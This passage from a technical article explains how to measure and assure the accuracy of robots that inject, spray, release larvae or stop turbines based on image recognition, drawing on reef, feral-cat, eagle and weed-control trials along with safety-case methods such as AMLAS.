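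After tests in the sheltered water of Moreton Bay, the robot moved to the reef, where people at first approved each injection. The New Daily's *The robot trying to save our Great Barrier Reef* had reported this plan in August 2015. Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that the robot spent many trials on a tether before the researchers let it act alone while they monitored it.

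None of these accounts mentions a shadow trial, but counting the proposed injections that people refuse provides some of the same information. The researchers were also watching through the robot's cameras, so they could have counted the visible starfish that it passed without proposing an injection.

### What the team published from the sea trials

In October 2016, Vision Systems Design reported that COTSBot had completed its field trials and could autonomously navigate difficult reefs, detect starfish and kill them. Dayoub told Cosmos that the robot's detection rate was "outstanding" in widely varying light and that its detection was "extremely precise".

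Neither article says how many starfish the robot came across, how many it missed or how many injections were wrong, and these counts can't be worked out from the 99 percent accuracy in ASME's article. At about 20 runs a day, 300 runs would take about 15 days, so many of them probably took place in the same water and light conditions.

The trials show that one robot could carry out the whole sequence on a real reef, from finding a starfish to injecting it. To judge how reliably it did so, a reef manager would need to know how many proposals the robot made, how many of those proposals people refused, how many injections hit a starfish, and how many starfish the divers found afterwards.

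Ten years later, in December 2026, Xinhua reported that divers were still doing the culling. According to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown-of-thorns Starfish Control Program*, crews on six vessels spent almost 20,000 diver hours on 234 reefs in the 2024–25 financial year and killed more than 73,000 starfish. They reduced starfish to sustainable densities at 84 percent of the sites where they worked.

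Those totals come to about 3.7 starfish per diver hour, or one every 16 minutes. COTSBot would need about 365 full loads of poison to inject the same total number of starfish. The accounts of its trials don't give its kills per hour, so a manager can't tell how much diving it would save.

### Divers miss starfish too

To measure how many starfish a robot misses, a team needs to know how many were there. Divers' counts are an incomplete ground truth because divers overlook many starfish too.

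Removing every starfish found and searching again is one way to find out how many the first search missed. *Detectability of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish and Consequences for Culling or Removal* (Pratchett and Caballes, 2025) reports such an experiment from Lizard Island in 1997. Two divers independently searched each of 40 strips, 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. They found 96 starfish on the first survey, 25 on the second and 11 on the third, all within five days.

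The first survey found 73 percent of the 132 starfish eventually removed. If each survey had a 70 percent chance of finding any given starfish, all three would miss 2.7 percent (0.3³), or about four starfish beyond the 132. The number missed could be higher, because a starfish can go two or three days without feeding or moving, so some may have been hidden on every visit.

*Mark-recapture* leaves the animals in place. Divers tag every starfish they find, search again and count how many of those they find already have tags. If they tag M animals, later find C, and R of those have tags, the estimated total is

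N = M · C / R

For example, if divers tag 60 starfish and later find 50, of which 40 have tags, they estimate a population of 75. Tagged starfish make up 80 percent of the second catch, so the divers assume that the 60 they tagged were also 80 percent of the population.

At Rib Reef, Pratchett and Caballes estimated in this way that there were 411 starfish. Divers had found 266 of them (65 percent) by day and 322 (78 percent) at night. By day, they found about half of the starfish up to 20 centimetres across, but 91 percent of those over 40 centimetres.

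The formula assumes that every animal is equally easy to find. Suppose a reef has 80 exposed starfish, each with a 90 percent chance of detection, and 20 hidden ones with a 10 percent chance. Each search finds about 74 animals, and about 65 appear in both. The formula then gives a total of 84. The divers would think they had found 88 percent of the starfish, although they had found only 74 percent.

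For *Joint estimation of crown of thorns (Acanthaster planci) densities*, MacNeil, Mellin and colleagues (2016) had teams search eight strips six times each within 24 hours, by day and by night. Their statistical model accounted for differences in each animal's size, whether it had a tag, the survey team and the time of day. It gave an average detection rate of 82 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 77 to 87 percent. MacNeil and colleagues warn that the method still underestimates the population if the animals nobody found differ from those that were found.

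Pratchett and Caballes compare these results with those from other methods. In a *manta tow*, a boat pulls a snorkeller over the reef. In a *SALAD survey* (scooter-assisted large area diver survey), two divers ride underwater scooters and can stop to look under coral.

| Survey | Share of starfish detected | How researchers estimated the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Manta tow | 22.7% | Intensive, repeated dives |
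| SALAD survey | 50.5% | Feeding scars |
| Dives at Rib Reef | 75.9% | Tagged animals, including night surveys |
| Dives at Lizard Island | 78.4% | Repeated removal |
| Dives at Undine and Rudder Reefs | 82.0% | Tagged animals over six surveys |
| Dives at Bowden and Shell Reefs | 88.2% | A second search for unmarked animals |

The Lizard Island figure is higher here because it averages the detection rates of separate strips, so a strip with one starfish counts as much as a strip with ten. The highest figure for dives comes from only two searches, which could easily have missed the same hidden animals. These rates also come from slow searches of small areas, and Pratchett and Caballes warn that detection may be worse at culling sites, which average 14 hectares.

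### Scoring a robot against imperfect divers

Suppose a strip of reef contains 100 starfish. Divers record 76 of them. The robot detects 60, all real, but only 50 are on the divers' list. If the team treats that list as complete, it will count the other 10 detections as false positives and report a precision of 83 percent instead of 100. It will also report a recall of 50/76, or 66 percent, although the robot found only 60 percent of the starfish.

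Divers can easily correct the precision figure by rechecking every place where the robot detected something that wasn't on their list. Recall is harder to correct because divers don't know where to look for starfish that both they and the robot missed.

The *double-observer* method treats the divers and the robot as two observers. It applies the mark-recapture formula to the 76 starfish that divers found, the 60 that the robot found and the 50 that both found, and estimates a total of 91. This is closer to the truth than the divers' 76, but still too low because both observers tend to miss the same starfish, those under coral. The robot's estimated recall also stays at 66 percent.

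A better test of recall uses animals already found by other means. Divers could locate starfish at night, when more are in the open, then run the robot over the same ground the next day. The test would then include some animals that had since gone into hiding. At Rib Reef, tagged starfish moved an average of 0.96 metres, but one moved 22.8 metres, so the team should finish within a day or so. Any tags must be hidden from the robot's camera, because a classifier might respond to them.

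The team can also plant starfish, or realistic models, at known positions and count how many the robot finds. People tend to put them where a camera can see them, so the result may overstate recall for wild animals. Known positions are more useful for testing whether the robot mistakes look-alikes for starfish. Divers could number 200 spiky corals along the route and record how many the robot proposes to inject. Corals don't move, so the team can repeat the test on the same corals in clear and murky water.

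Matching the robot's detections to the divers' records can introduce errors. GPS doesn't work underwater, and positions there are often wrong by a metre or more. At Rib Reef's density of about 913 starfish per hectare, starfish would be only 1.7 metres from their nearest neighbour on average if scattered at random. A team relying on position alone could easily pair a detection with the wrong starfish, so it should compare photographs as well.

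The divers should search without knowing what the robot found. Otherwise they will look harder where it reported a starfish, and their count will match the robot's more often than it should.

### Five survey tools on the same reefs

Lawrence, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative comparison of tools for monitoring the abundance of crown-of-thorns starfish*, compared tools side by side instead of assuming that one of them gave the truth. In March 2023, they took five tools to 16 sites on seven reefs:

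- manta tows;
- SALAD surveys;
- culling dives, with the number of starfish killed per minute as the measure;
- environmental DNA, which reveals starfish from traces of their DNA in seawater;
- ReefScan, the towed cameras used by the COTS Surveillance System.

Culling came last at each site because it would have changed what the other tools found. With a fixed order, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of its place in the sequence. They accepted this because a random order was impractical.

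They then worked out what each tool should record at a given culling rate. The brackets show 95 percent *prediction intervals*, ranges that should contain a new observation 95 percent of the time.

| Starfish culled per minute | Starfish and scars per hectare, SALAD | Manta tows with feeding scars | Water samples with starfish DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 (2.7–22.3) | 24% (0–100%) | 19% (0–50%) |
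| 0.04 | 20.6 (6.6–42.4) | 40% (0–100%) | 54% (17–92%) |
| 0.08 | 28.0 (9.4–63.0) | 50% (0–100%) | 68% (33–100%) |

The lower two rows show the thresholds managers use for control, 0.04 where coral covers less than 40 percent of the reef and 0.08 elsewhere. The manta tow's interval covers every possible result, so tows at one site are almost useless for estimating its culling rate. Divers culled more than 50 starfish at four sites where the manta tows had recorded scars but no starfish.

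In the top row, where divers killed nothing, the model still predicts 9.5 starfish and scars per hectare on a SALAD survey. Lawrence and colleagues call the equivalent density unrealistic and want more data, but they also point out that a dive can find no starfish where a few remain. A robot scored against a culling dive therefore isn't necessarily wrong when it finds a starfish that the divers didn't.

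The comparison found no "gold standard", though SALAD surveys may come closest to the true density of adult and sub-adult starfish. It gives no detection rate for the cameras because automated starfish detection wasn't reliable enough at the time. The COTS Control Innovation Program's *CCIP RT 01 Operationalise Monitoring Design Plan* describes later pilot trials at 18 reefs in January and February 2025, which compared the cameras' automated detections with manta tows and DNA samples.

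The 2023 cameras did measure coral cover, but the results varied between trips. One version, mounted on the back of the boat, gave almost twice the coral cover of the manta tows on the first trip but much lower estimates on a second trip in January 2024. The reefs on the second trip had a different range of coral cover, and the crews used the tools together instead of one after the other. A comparison from one trip may therefore not hold on the next, even with the same kind of camera.

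### From recognising starfish to reducing them

A robot can recognise starfish well and still leave most of them alive. The share it kills is roughly

K = v · r · a · h

where v is the share of starfish visible to its camera, r is its recall for those, a is the share of detected starfish that it decides to inject, and h is the share of injections that succeed. If half the starfish are visible and the other three values are 90 percent, the robot kills 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 36 percent. Raising recall from 90 to 99 percent would add less than 4 points. Searching at night, or from more angles, could add far more.

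These values are only illustrative, but the SALAD detection rate of about 50 percent suggests that visibility could easily be the largest loss. Recall measured on labelled pictures does not include that loss.

A team could measure whether starfish numbers fall instead of measuring the separate factors, but that requires many sites. According to the calibration by Lawrence and colleagues, when the culling rate drops from 0.08 to 0.04 per minute, the count on a SALAD survey drops from 28.0 to 20.6 starfish and scars per hectare. The two prediction intervals overlap almost entirely, so before-and-after surveys at one site couldn't reliably detect even a halving of the culling rate.

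The team would also need similar sites without a robot, because starfish numbers change for other reasons too. Choosing the robot's sites at random would prevent the team from picking those where it expects the robot to do well.

### Agreement with an ecologist on coral drops

Raine and colleagues tested a coral-dropping system from a crewed boat. The system analysed 5.5 images a second, and its results matched an ecologist's on 77.8 percent of images.

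A system that never dropped a coral would have achieved much of that agreement. The agreement rate, together with the system's precision and recall, implies that the ecologist chose to drop a coral in about 28.5 percent of images, so never dropping one would have matched the ecologist's choice in the other 71.5 percent.

The system would have dropped a coral slightly more often than the ecologist, in about 32 percent of images, but often in different places.

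*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if the system and the ecologist each kept their own number of drops but placed them independently. For this system, c is about 0.58 and κ is about 0.47. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The system had clearly learned something about what makes a good site, but it was far from reproducing the ecologist's choices.

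Agreement with one ecologist is also only a proxy for coral survival, which is the result that matters. An ecologist can be wrong about a site, and a coral can land upside down or roll into sand. Raine and colleagues don't report survival. To measure it, a team would have to revisit corals dropped by the system and by the ecologist, preferably without knowing who dropped each one.

### How many coral larvae FloatyBoats wasted

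A related machine had far better figures. *Reconfigurable Robots for Scaling Reef Restoration* (Mou, Tsai and Dunbabin, 2022) describes FloatyBoats, small inflatable robot boats that release coral larvae from a 100-litre bag. A camera points down at the seabed, and a classifier turns the pump on over suitable ground and off elsewhere. The team used two boats at Lizard Island in 2021.

People later labelled the images that the boats had recorded, and the team compared those labels with what the classifier had decided.

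| | Loomis Reef | Watson's Reef |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable ground, share of area | 46.85% | 90.41% |
| Larvae wasted with the pump always on | 53.15% | 9.59% |
| Area where the classifier released larvae over unsuitable ground | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| The same errors as a share of unsuitable ground | 0.17% | 1.04% |
| Missed ground as a share of suitable ground | 1.24% | 1.25% |

The first three rows come from the paper, and the last two follow from its figures. Mou and colleagues report less than 0.1 percent "wasted larvae" at Loomis, but the underlying figure, 0.09 percent, is a share of the whole area. If the pump ran at a steady rate, it released about 0.19 percent of the larvae over unsuitable ground.

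The wasted share looks the same on both reefs, even though the false positive rate was six times as high at Watson's Reef, because there was too little unsuitable ground there for the errors to affect the total much. A reef manager who used the 0.10 percent figure for a mostly sandy reef would underestimate the waste.

Both coral systems use versions of the same small neural network, so the software alone probably doesn't explain the gap between them. FloatyBoats treated hard coral and solid rock as suitable, and sand, algae and loose rubble as unsuitable. Raine and colleagues' system had to make a finer distinction, because it had to avoid both sand and existing coral and pick out the bare, solid ground between them.

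The ground truth also differed. FloatyBoats' labels came from the same pictures that the classifier had used, so rubble that looked like rock could be both labelled and classified as rock. The results for the pump that was always on were calculated, not measured with a second boat. The trial measured where the boat released larvae, but not how many became corals. Larvae drift before they settle, so releasing them above good ground doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

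FloatyBoats covered 1,090 square metres, compared with about 50 by hand in the same period. That gain doesn't depend on the classifier, because a boat with its pump always on would have covered the same area.

### Felixers and feral cats

The Felixer has a photo-only setting that records the animals that pass and whether it would have fired, without releasing poison. Operators can use this setting to test the device at each new site before loading it.

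When someone cites a Felixer trial, it matters which version was tested. Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Target specificity of the Felixer grooming "trap"*, tested the original units, which used rangefinders. The camera and classifier in later units may well reject more non-targets, but the earlier trial can't show how many more, because it tested a different way of recognising animals.

Specificity trials also don't measure how many cats the device removes. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, put 20 devices in a fenced 2,600-hectare area of arid South Australia for six weeks. Cat numbers fell by about two-thirds. The fence contributed to this drop because it kept new cats from easily replacing the dead ones. In open country, the same devices could kill as many cats but reduce the population less.

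That result is weak evidence of safety elsewhere. The area had no koalas or bush turkeys, which later set off Felixers on Kangaroo Island and in the Queensland rainforest. A few weeks in photo-only mode at those sites would probably have revealed the problem before the Felixers sprayed any animal.

### IdentiFlight and eagle deaths

Researchers have published both recognition errors and bird deaths for IdentiFlight. *Automated monitoring for birds in flight* (McClure, Martinson and Allison, 2018) compared the system with human observers at a wind farm in Wyoming. The system detected 96 percent of the bird flights that the observers recorded, and 562 percent more birds than they did. If the researchers had used the observers' list as ground truth, they would have counted most of the system's real detections as false.

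In a check of identification using photographs, the system classified 9 of 149 eagles as other birds, a false negative rate of 6 percent, and 287 of 1,013 other birds as eagles, a false positive rate of 28 percent. Only 140 of the 427 birds it classified as eagles, or 33 percent, were eagles.

In the Californian study by Duerr and colleagues, precision dropped again between recognition and action. About 29 percent of the records that the program labelled "eagle" were correct. The system issued 850 orders to stop a turbine for eagles and 5,439 for other birds, so only 14 percent of its orders were for eagles. A bird can produce many records but few orders, or the reverse, depending on how it flies. A wind farm that estimated its lost power from the recognition figures alone would have expected fewer needless stops.

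In *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2021), McClure, Rolek and colleagues tested whether IdentiFlight saves eagles by comparing the change in deaths at a Wyoming wind farm after it installed the system with the change at a nearby farm that didn't have it. They estimated that deaths fell by 63 percent at the first farm, to 0.37 times their earlier level, and rose by 113 percent at the second, to 2.13 times. Dividing 0.37 by 2.13 gives 0.17, which is how they arrived at a reduction of about 82 percent relative to the second farm.

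The result depends heavily on the second farm. If deaths there had stayed level, the same data from the first farm would have given a reduction of 63 percent. The comparison assumes that deaths at the first farm would have risen as steeply without IdentiFlight. With only one farm using the system and one without it, nobody can check how much trends in deaths usually differ between farms.

McClure and colleagues defended the finding with a further analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2022). Huso and Dalthorp disputed the finding in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2023).

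Small counts make such disputes hard to settle. Suppose searchers find 10 dead eagles before a system starts and 4 in an equal period afterwards. The observed reduction is 60 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 91 percent reduction to a 39 percent increase. Searchers also miss some carcasses and scavengers remove others, so researchers put out carcasses at known places to estimate the share found. Correcting the counts with this estimate adds more uncertainty.

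IdentiFlight probably prevents some eagle deaths, since it recognises most eagles and stops turbines for them. The disagreement is over whether the death counts show this and how large the effect is. A trial in which several wind farms took turns running with the system on and off would give a much clearer answer than a trial at one pair of farms.

### Weed sprayers

Results are easier to measure for weed sprayers because weeds stay in place, a field can hold many test strips, and testers can count the dead weeds a few weeks later.

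The indoor test by Rasool and colleagues, on 15 potted plants, could show whether a detector opened the right nozzle, but not the effect of wind, dust, bouncing or overlapping leaves. Timing also matters more in a field. A sprayer travelling at 10 kilometres an hour moves 28 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a small delay can put the herbicide beside a weed that the detector recognised correctly.

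*Precise Robotic Weed Spot-Spraying for Reduced Herbicide Usage and Improved Environmental Outcomes* (Rahimi Azghadi, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) compared spot-spraying with spraying the whole crop on sugarcane farms in Queensland. Spot-spraying was 97 percent as effective at controlling weeds and used 35 percent less herbicide. On strips with few weeds, it used up to 65 percent less.

The saving varies so much because it depends on the number of weeds as well as on recognition. If each detection makes the machine spray an area A, and weeds grow at random with n per square metre, the share of ground it sprays is about

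1 − exp(−nA)

With a spray area A of 0.25 square metres, a robot with perfect recognition would spray 12 percent of the ground at 0.5 weeds per square metre and 71 percent at 5 weeds per square metre. At the higher density, it would save only 29 percent of the herbicide. A smaller spray area would save more but require more accurate aim.

Overlapping spray can also hide recognition errors. In a dense patch, a missed weed may get herbicide meant for its neighbour, so the machine can kill more weeds than it detects. An isolated weed that is missed gets no such spray, and it may seed a clean part of the field. A good trial would therefore count surviving weeds separately in sparse and dense strips, and measure herbicide on the crop as well as the litres used.

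## Safety arguments, error reports and checks after release

A reef manager can't decide from trial results alone whether to let a robot inject starfish unsupervised. Someone also has to choose how much harm is acceptable and explain why the trials show that the robot will cause less. Engineers set this out in a *safety case*, made up of a claim that harm will stay below the acceptable level, the evidence for that claim and an argument connecting the two. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that UK regulation requires safety cases for nuclear energy.

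Suppose a team claims that a starfish robot will make at most 0.5 bad injections per hectare under stated conditions. An injection can be bad because the classifier accepts a non-target, or because the needle misses a real starfish and lodges in coral. The team allows half of this total for each cause. If there are 2,000 non-targets per hectare, the classifier can wrongly accept at most one in 8,000. If the robot injects eight starfish per hectare, the needle can miss at most about 3 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues make this kind of calculation with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities.

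The figure of 0.5 also needs a justification. UK safety law uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means weighing any further reduction against its cost. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. On the reef, divers are the existing system, so a manager who adopted the French rule would first have to count how many bad injections the divers make. Dong and colleagues had the same difficulty with underwater inspection robots, and urge operators to start recording how well divers and remote pilots perform.

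### AMLAS, applied to a starfish robot

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for the part of a safety case that concerns a trained classifier. The method has six stages and produces 34 documents, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians.

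In stage one, scoping, the team decides what the classifier is responsible for. They describe the reef, the robot and anything else that can prevent a bad injection. If a stereo camera measures each object and rejects half of those mistaken for starfish because they are the wrong size, the classifier is allowed to wrongly accept one non-target in 4,000 instead of one in 8,000. The limit can also be looser if a person approves injections, but the team has to account for people trusting the machine too much.

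In stage two, the team turns the allowance into testable requirements. Some concern performance, such as accepting no more than one non-target in 8,000 and finding at least 75 percent of visible starfish. Others concern robustness, meaning that performance must hold as conditions vary. For this robot, the robustness requirements might cover daylight, depths of 3 to 12 metres, and a beam attenuation coefficient *c* of up to 0.63 per metre at a height of 1.1 metres.

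Those limits become the robot's declared *operating conditions*. The robot can check depth, light and water clarity, and stop when one is out of range. A person has to check before the dive whether the reef has a coral that was missing from the robot's tests, because the robot can't easily do this.

In stage three, which covers data, the team collects separate images for development, internal testing and final verification, and looks for gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Ten look-alikes at three levels each of water clarity, light and height would make 270 combinations. Many combinations will have no pictures, and the team has to explain which gaps are acceptable.

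Labels also need care. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

In stage four, the developers train the classifier and log their choices, including the threshold and the reason for it. In stage five, people independent of the developers test the finished classifier on images that the developers have never seen. They look for realistic conditions that make it fail, such as a spiky coral at dusk in water near the clarity limit. They can also try to prove mathematically that the classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by a tiny amount. Hawkins and colleagues caution that such a proof is little guide to how well a classifier will work in rain, and the same is surely true of murky water.

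In stage six, the team installs the classifier on the robot and tests the two together, for example in a shadow trial. The team also lists the errors it expects and how the robot will respond to each.

A team could follow all six AMLAS stages and still produce a weak safety case. One sample requirement in the guidance says a component should identify any person present "with an accuracy of at least 0.93", but sets no separate limits on misses and false alarms. In another example, a car's pedestrian detector falls short of 80 percent accuracy in some frames, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. This corrects chance errors but not a mistake repeated in every frame. AMLAS also leaves the acceptable error rate and the size of the test to the team.

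### Weighting errors by how often they will arise

A classifier's error rate in use depends on what it encounters. The *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input will occur. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate how often each cell occurs and how often the classifier fails there, and add up the products:

λ = Σ_i Op_i · λ_i

Here Op_i is the share of inputs that fall in cell *i*, λ_i is the failure rate in that cell, and λ is the overall failure rate. An invented example with three cells, covering only non-targets, shows how it works:

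| Non-target | Share of non-targets | False positive rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object in clear water | 80% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Ordinary object in murky water | 15% | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Spiky coral in any water | 5% | 1% | 0.050% |
| All | 100% | | 0.073% |

Spiky corals make up 5 percent of the objects but cause two-thirds of the errors. On a reef where they make up 20 percent of the objects and ordinary objects in clear water make up 65 percent, the overall error rate is 0.22 percent, three times as high with the same software. A manager who knows the error rate for each cell can recalculate the overall rate for a new reef after a quick survey of its corals.

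Dong and colleagues use far smaller cells, each containing only nearly identical images. To estimate a cell's failure rate, they make many slightly altered copies of an image and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They can't test every cell, so they test a random sample and weight the results by how common each cell is. The method rests on seven assumptions:

- Images with different correct answers differ by at least some minimum amount, which the team can estimate from its data.
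- The collected images represent what the robot will meet in use.
- All images in a cell have the same correct answer.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
- All variations within a cell are equally likely.
- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- Most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of the cells.

The assumption about representative images often fails, because teams deliberately collect extra pictures of rare targets. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the images to correct for this. The assumption about random guessing is more worrying for a robot that injects starfish. If a cell has no labelled images, the basic version of the method treats the classifier's own majority vote as the correct answer. If the classifier always mistakes a certain coral for a starfish, the method therefore counts those answers as correct. The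 version for photographs tests only around images that the team already has, so it leaves out any coral that nobody photographed.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. A fault tree linked misclassification to the vehicle coming too close to the equipment. To estimate how common each image was, the program compressed it from almost 200,000 numbers to eight. They removed images with more than one labelled object, which a reef robot's team could rarely do. The vehicle was not tested in real water, so the case shows how to do the calculation but not whether it predicts errors at sea.

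They also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training on images altered to fool the classifier had made the simulated vehicle more reliable, but it lowered the robot's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Such training can therefore make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in an image but less accurate on the original images.

### What standards and laws cover

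Two international standards cover similar problems, but both are for road vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera program that misreads a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in vehicles. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* combines ISO 21448 with AMLAS. A reef team can borrow procedures from both standards in a similar way, but it has to work out its own hazards and limits.

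In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to this regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text quoted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The regulation may therefore apply for up to 18 months without its detailed AI requirements. During that time, manufacturers can use standards approved under the AI Act, and the general safety requirements still apply.

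EUROGIP's examples of AI with a safety function are an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. A camera that stops a weed sprayer when someone steps in front of it would probably count as AI with a safety function. The same sprayer's weed detector probably wouldn't, because mistaking a crop for a weed doesn't injure anyone. The rules for high-risk AI may therefore not cover the classifier that decides what to spray or inject. EU law doesn't apply to a robot used only on the Great Barrier Reef.

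Pesticide, wildlife and marine park approvals deal more directly with harm to other species. In 2018, QUT said that a next step for RangerBot was getting approvals from the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority. The Felixer cat trap uses 1080, a tightly controlled poison. For one trial of the trap in Western Australia, the state conservation department, DBCA, lists approval from its animal ethics committee, a permit from the national pesticide regulator, a 1080 risk assessment and approval from the health department.

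Ordinary users must also meet conditions. According to *Feral cat management tool*, operators must complete an accreditation package before they can get poison cartridges, and they must follow the regulator's label. New units must also go through a photo-only phase. According to the same page, older units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas, malleefowl, Cape Barren geese and small dogs. In New South Wales, under a pesticide control order from the NSW EPA (2020), each location where someone proposes to use the cartridges counts as a separate bait site.

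A photo-only phase is most useful if someone decides beforehand how many false firings are too many. Moseby, McGregor and Read set a limit of 5 percent for non-targets in their fenced-paddock trial, reported in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*. None of the 1,024 passing non-target objects set off a Felixer, although the limit would have allowed about 50 firings. If the passes were independent, the true rate was probably below 0.3 percent. But the objects included people and vehicles, and the same animals may have passed many times.

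Besides recognition, the Felixer's safety depends on the choice of poison and how it reaches an animal. *Target specificity of the felixer grooming 'trap'* explains that both make cats and foxes more vulnerable than other wildlife. An animal that the device fires at by mistake may survive if it doesn't lick off the gel. A starfish robot has no similar safeguard after it has injected an animal.

Upgrades can make the evidence behind an approval out of date. DBCA's trial used version 3.1 units. WAFCWG, a Western Australian feral cat working group, now refers to version 3.2 with AI and says a lease includes software and hardware upgrades.

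### A form for reporting errors

A team can put the evidence for its claim into a short standard form. The entries below are invented, and the 60,000 non-targets correspond to 30 hectares. In the last column, "AMLAS" marks items that Hawkins and colleagues call for, and "reasoning" marks items that follow from the arguments in earlier sections.

| Item | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Detector 4.1, camera B, threshold 0.9995 | AMLAS |
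| Operating conditions | Daylight, 3–12 metres deep, *c* up to 0.63 per metre, 1.1 metres above the reef | AMLAS |
| Test sites and dates | 12 reefs, 30 days, March to August | AMLAS for matching the conditions of use, reasoning for listing reefs and days |
| Split rule | No test reef used in training | AMLAS for unseen data, reasoning for whole reefs |
| Ground truth | Two divers who didn't know the robot's answers | AMLAS for checking labels, reasoning for hiding the answers |
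| Non-targets | 3 of 60,000 wrongly accepted (95% interval 0.001–0.015%) | AMLAS for the rate, reasoning for the counts and interval |
| Starfish | 240 of 300 accepted, 24 undecided, 36 missed (recall 80%, interval 75–84%) | As above |
| Needle | 6 misses in 200 injections approved by a person (interval 1.1–6.4%) | Reasoning |
| Errors by water clarity | Clear: 1 of 45,000. Near the limit: 2 of 15,000 | AMLAS |
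| Errors by look-alike | Spiky corals: 2 of 1,000. Sea cucumbers: 0 of 400. Other objects: 1 of 58,600 | Reasoning |
| Abstentions | 24 starfish and 90 non-targets | Reasoning |
| Wrong targets by area and dive | 0.1 per hectare, 2 on the worst dive | Reasoning |

The classifier wrongly accepted non-targets at a rate of one in 20,000, well below the claimed limit of one in 8,000. But the upper end of the confidence interval is about one in 6,800, so the trial is too small to support the claim. A trial twice the size with the same error rate would be large enough if the errors were independent.

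The needle missed 3 percent of the time, almost exactly the limit, so the team would need a huge number of injections to show that the true miss rate is below the limit. More testing is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and the team would do better to improve the robot's aim.

The row for look-alikes matters most to a manager of a different reef. The robot accepted spiky corals as targets 40 times as often as it accepted non-targets in general. Spiky corals made up less than 2 percent of the objects in this trial, but if they made up 10 percent, the same rates would give about 0.43 wrong targets per hectare, over the 0.25 allowed. The operating conditions should therefore exclude reefs with that many spiky corals until the robot gets better at rejecting them.

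### Checks after release

Even a good trial covers only a small part of what a robot will meet in years of use. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, require logs that help identify risks and monitor the system after sale, according to the text published by Better Regulation. A starfish robot should save pictures from before and after every injection, with the score, position, depth, water clarity and software version. Reviewers can then check every injection, and divers can inspect the sites of doubtful ones.

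Reviewers should also check a random sample of the objects that the robot rejected, because the injection pictures don't show missed starfish. A small sample can easily miss these errors. If one rejected object in 1,000 is a starfish, a random sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing none. The team also needs divers to search some areas after the robot, since the sample doesn't include starfish that never appeared on camera.

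A *drift alarm* warns that conditions or behaviour have changed. Hawkins and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the inputs still resemble the training data. A team could also track how many objects the robot proposes to inject per hectare, but this number is hard to interpret because it could fall if the cull is working or the lens is dirty, and rise if there are more starfish or a new look-alike.

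Fixed reference objects give a clearer signal. For example, the robot could pass the same 50 numbered corals at the start of each dive. If the starfish scores it gives them rise from one week to the next, the cause is probably a change in the water, light, camera or software, because the corals have hardly changed.

The team should also set its stop rules in advance. At the allowed rate of 0.25 wrong targets per hectare, a three-hectare mission would produce 0.75 on average. If errors are independent, a robot at that limit would make three or more on about 4 percent of missions, and four or more on less than 1 percent. Stopping all further missions after three wrong targets in a single mission would therefore catch a bad robot quickly and rarely stop an acceptable one. One wrong action against a protected animal should be enough to stop further missions.

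A robot can't apply this rule during a dive, because it doesn't know which of its injections were wrong. But it can stop when the water is too murky, when a camera fails, or when it has made more injections than the reef is likely to need. The simplest limit is the amount of poison it carries. A new robot sent out with 20 doses can make at most 20 bad injections before a person looks at the pictures.

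Under AMLAS, a team has to repeat the deployment stage for every update. How much else it has to retest depends on the change:

- If only the threshold changes, the team can apply the new one to the logged scores, as long as the robot saved scores for rejected objects too.
- A new classifier needs a test on stored images from reefs left out of its training, then a short shadow trial. The team has to keep adding fresh images so that the test stays fair.
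- A new camera or lens needs a full shadow trial, because the stored pictures no longer match what the robot records, the same mismatch that hurt the COTS Surveillance System's first detector.

### Cost, and how much testing is enough

These safeguards cost money and delay the robots' use while starfish go on eating coral, so objections to them have some force. But a trial need not be large compared with the existing cull. If divers spent 10 hours searching each of 30 hectares, the 300 hours would be about 1.5 percent of the diver hours that the control programme used in 2024–25. Boats, labelling and staff would add to that, but one trial can serve every robot of the same version on similar reefs.

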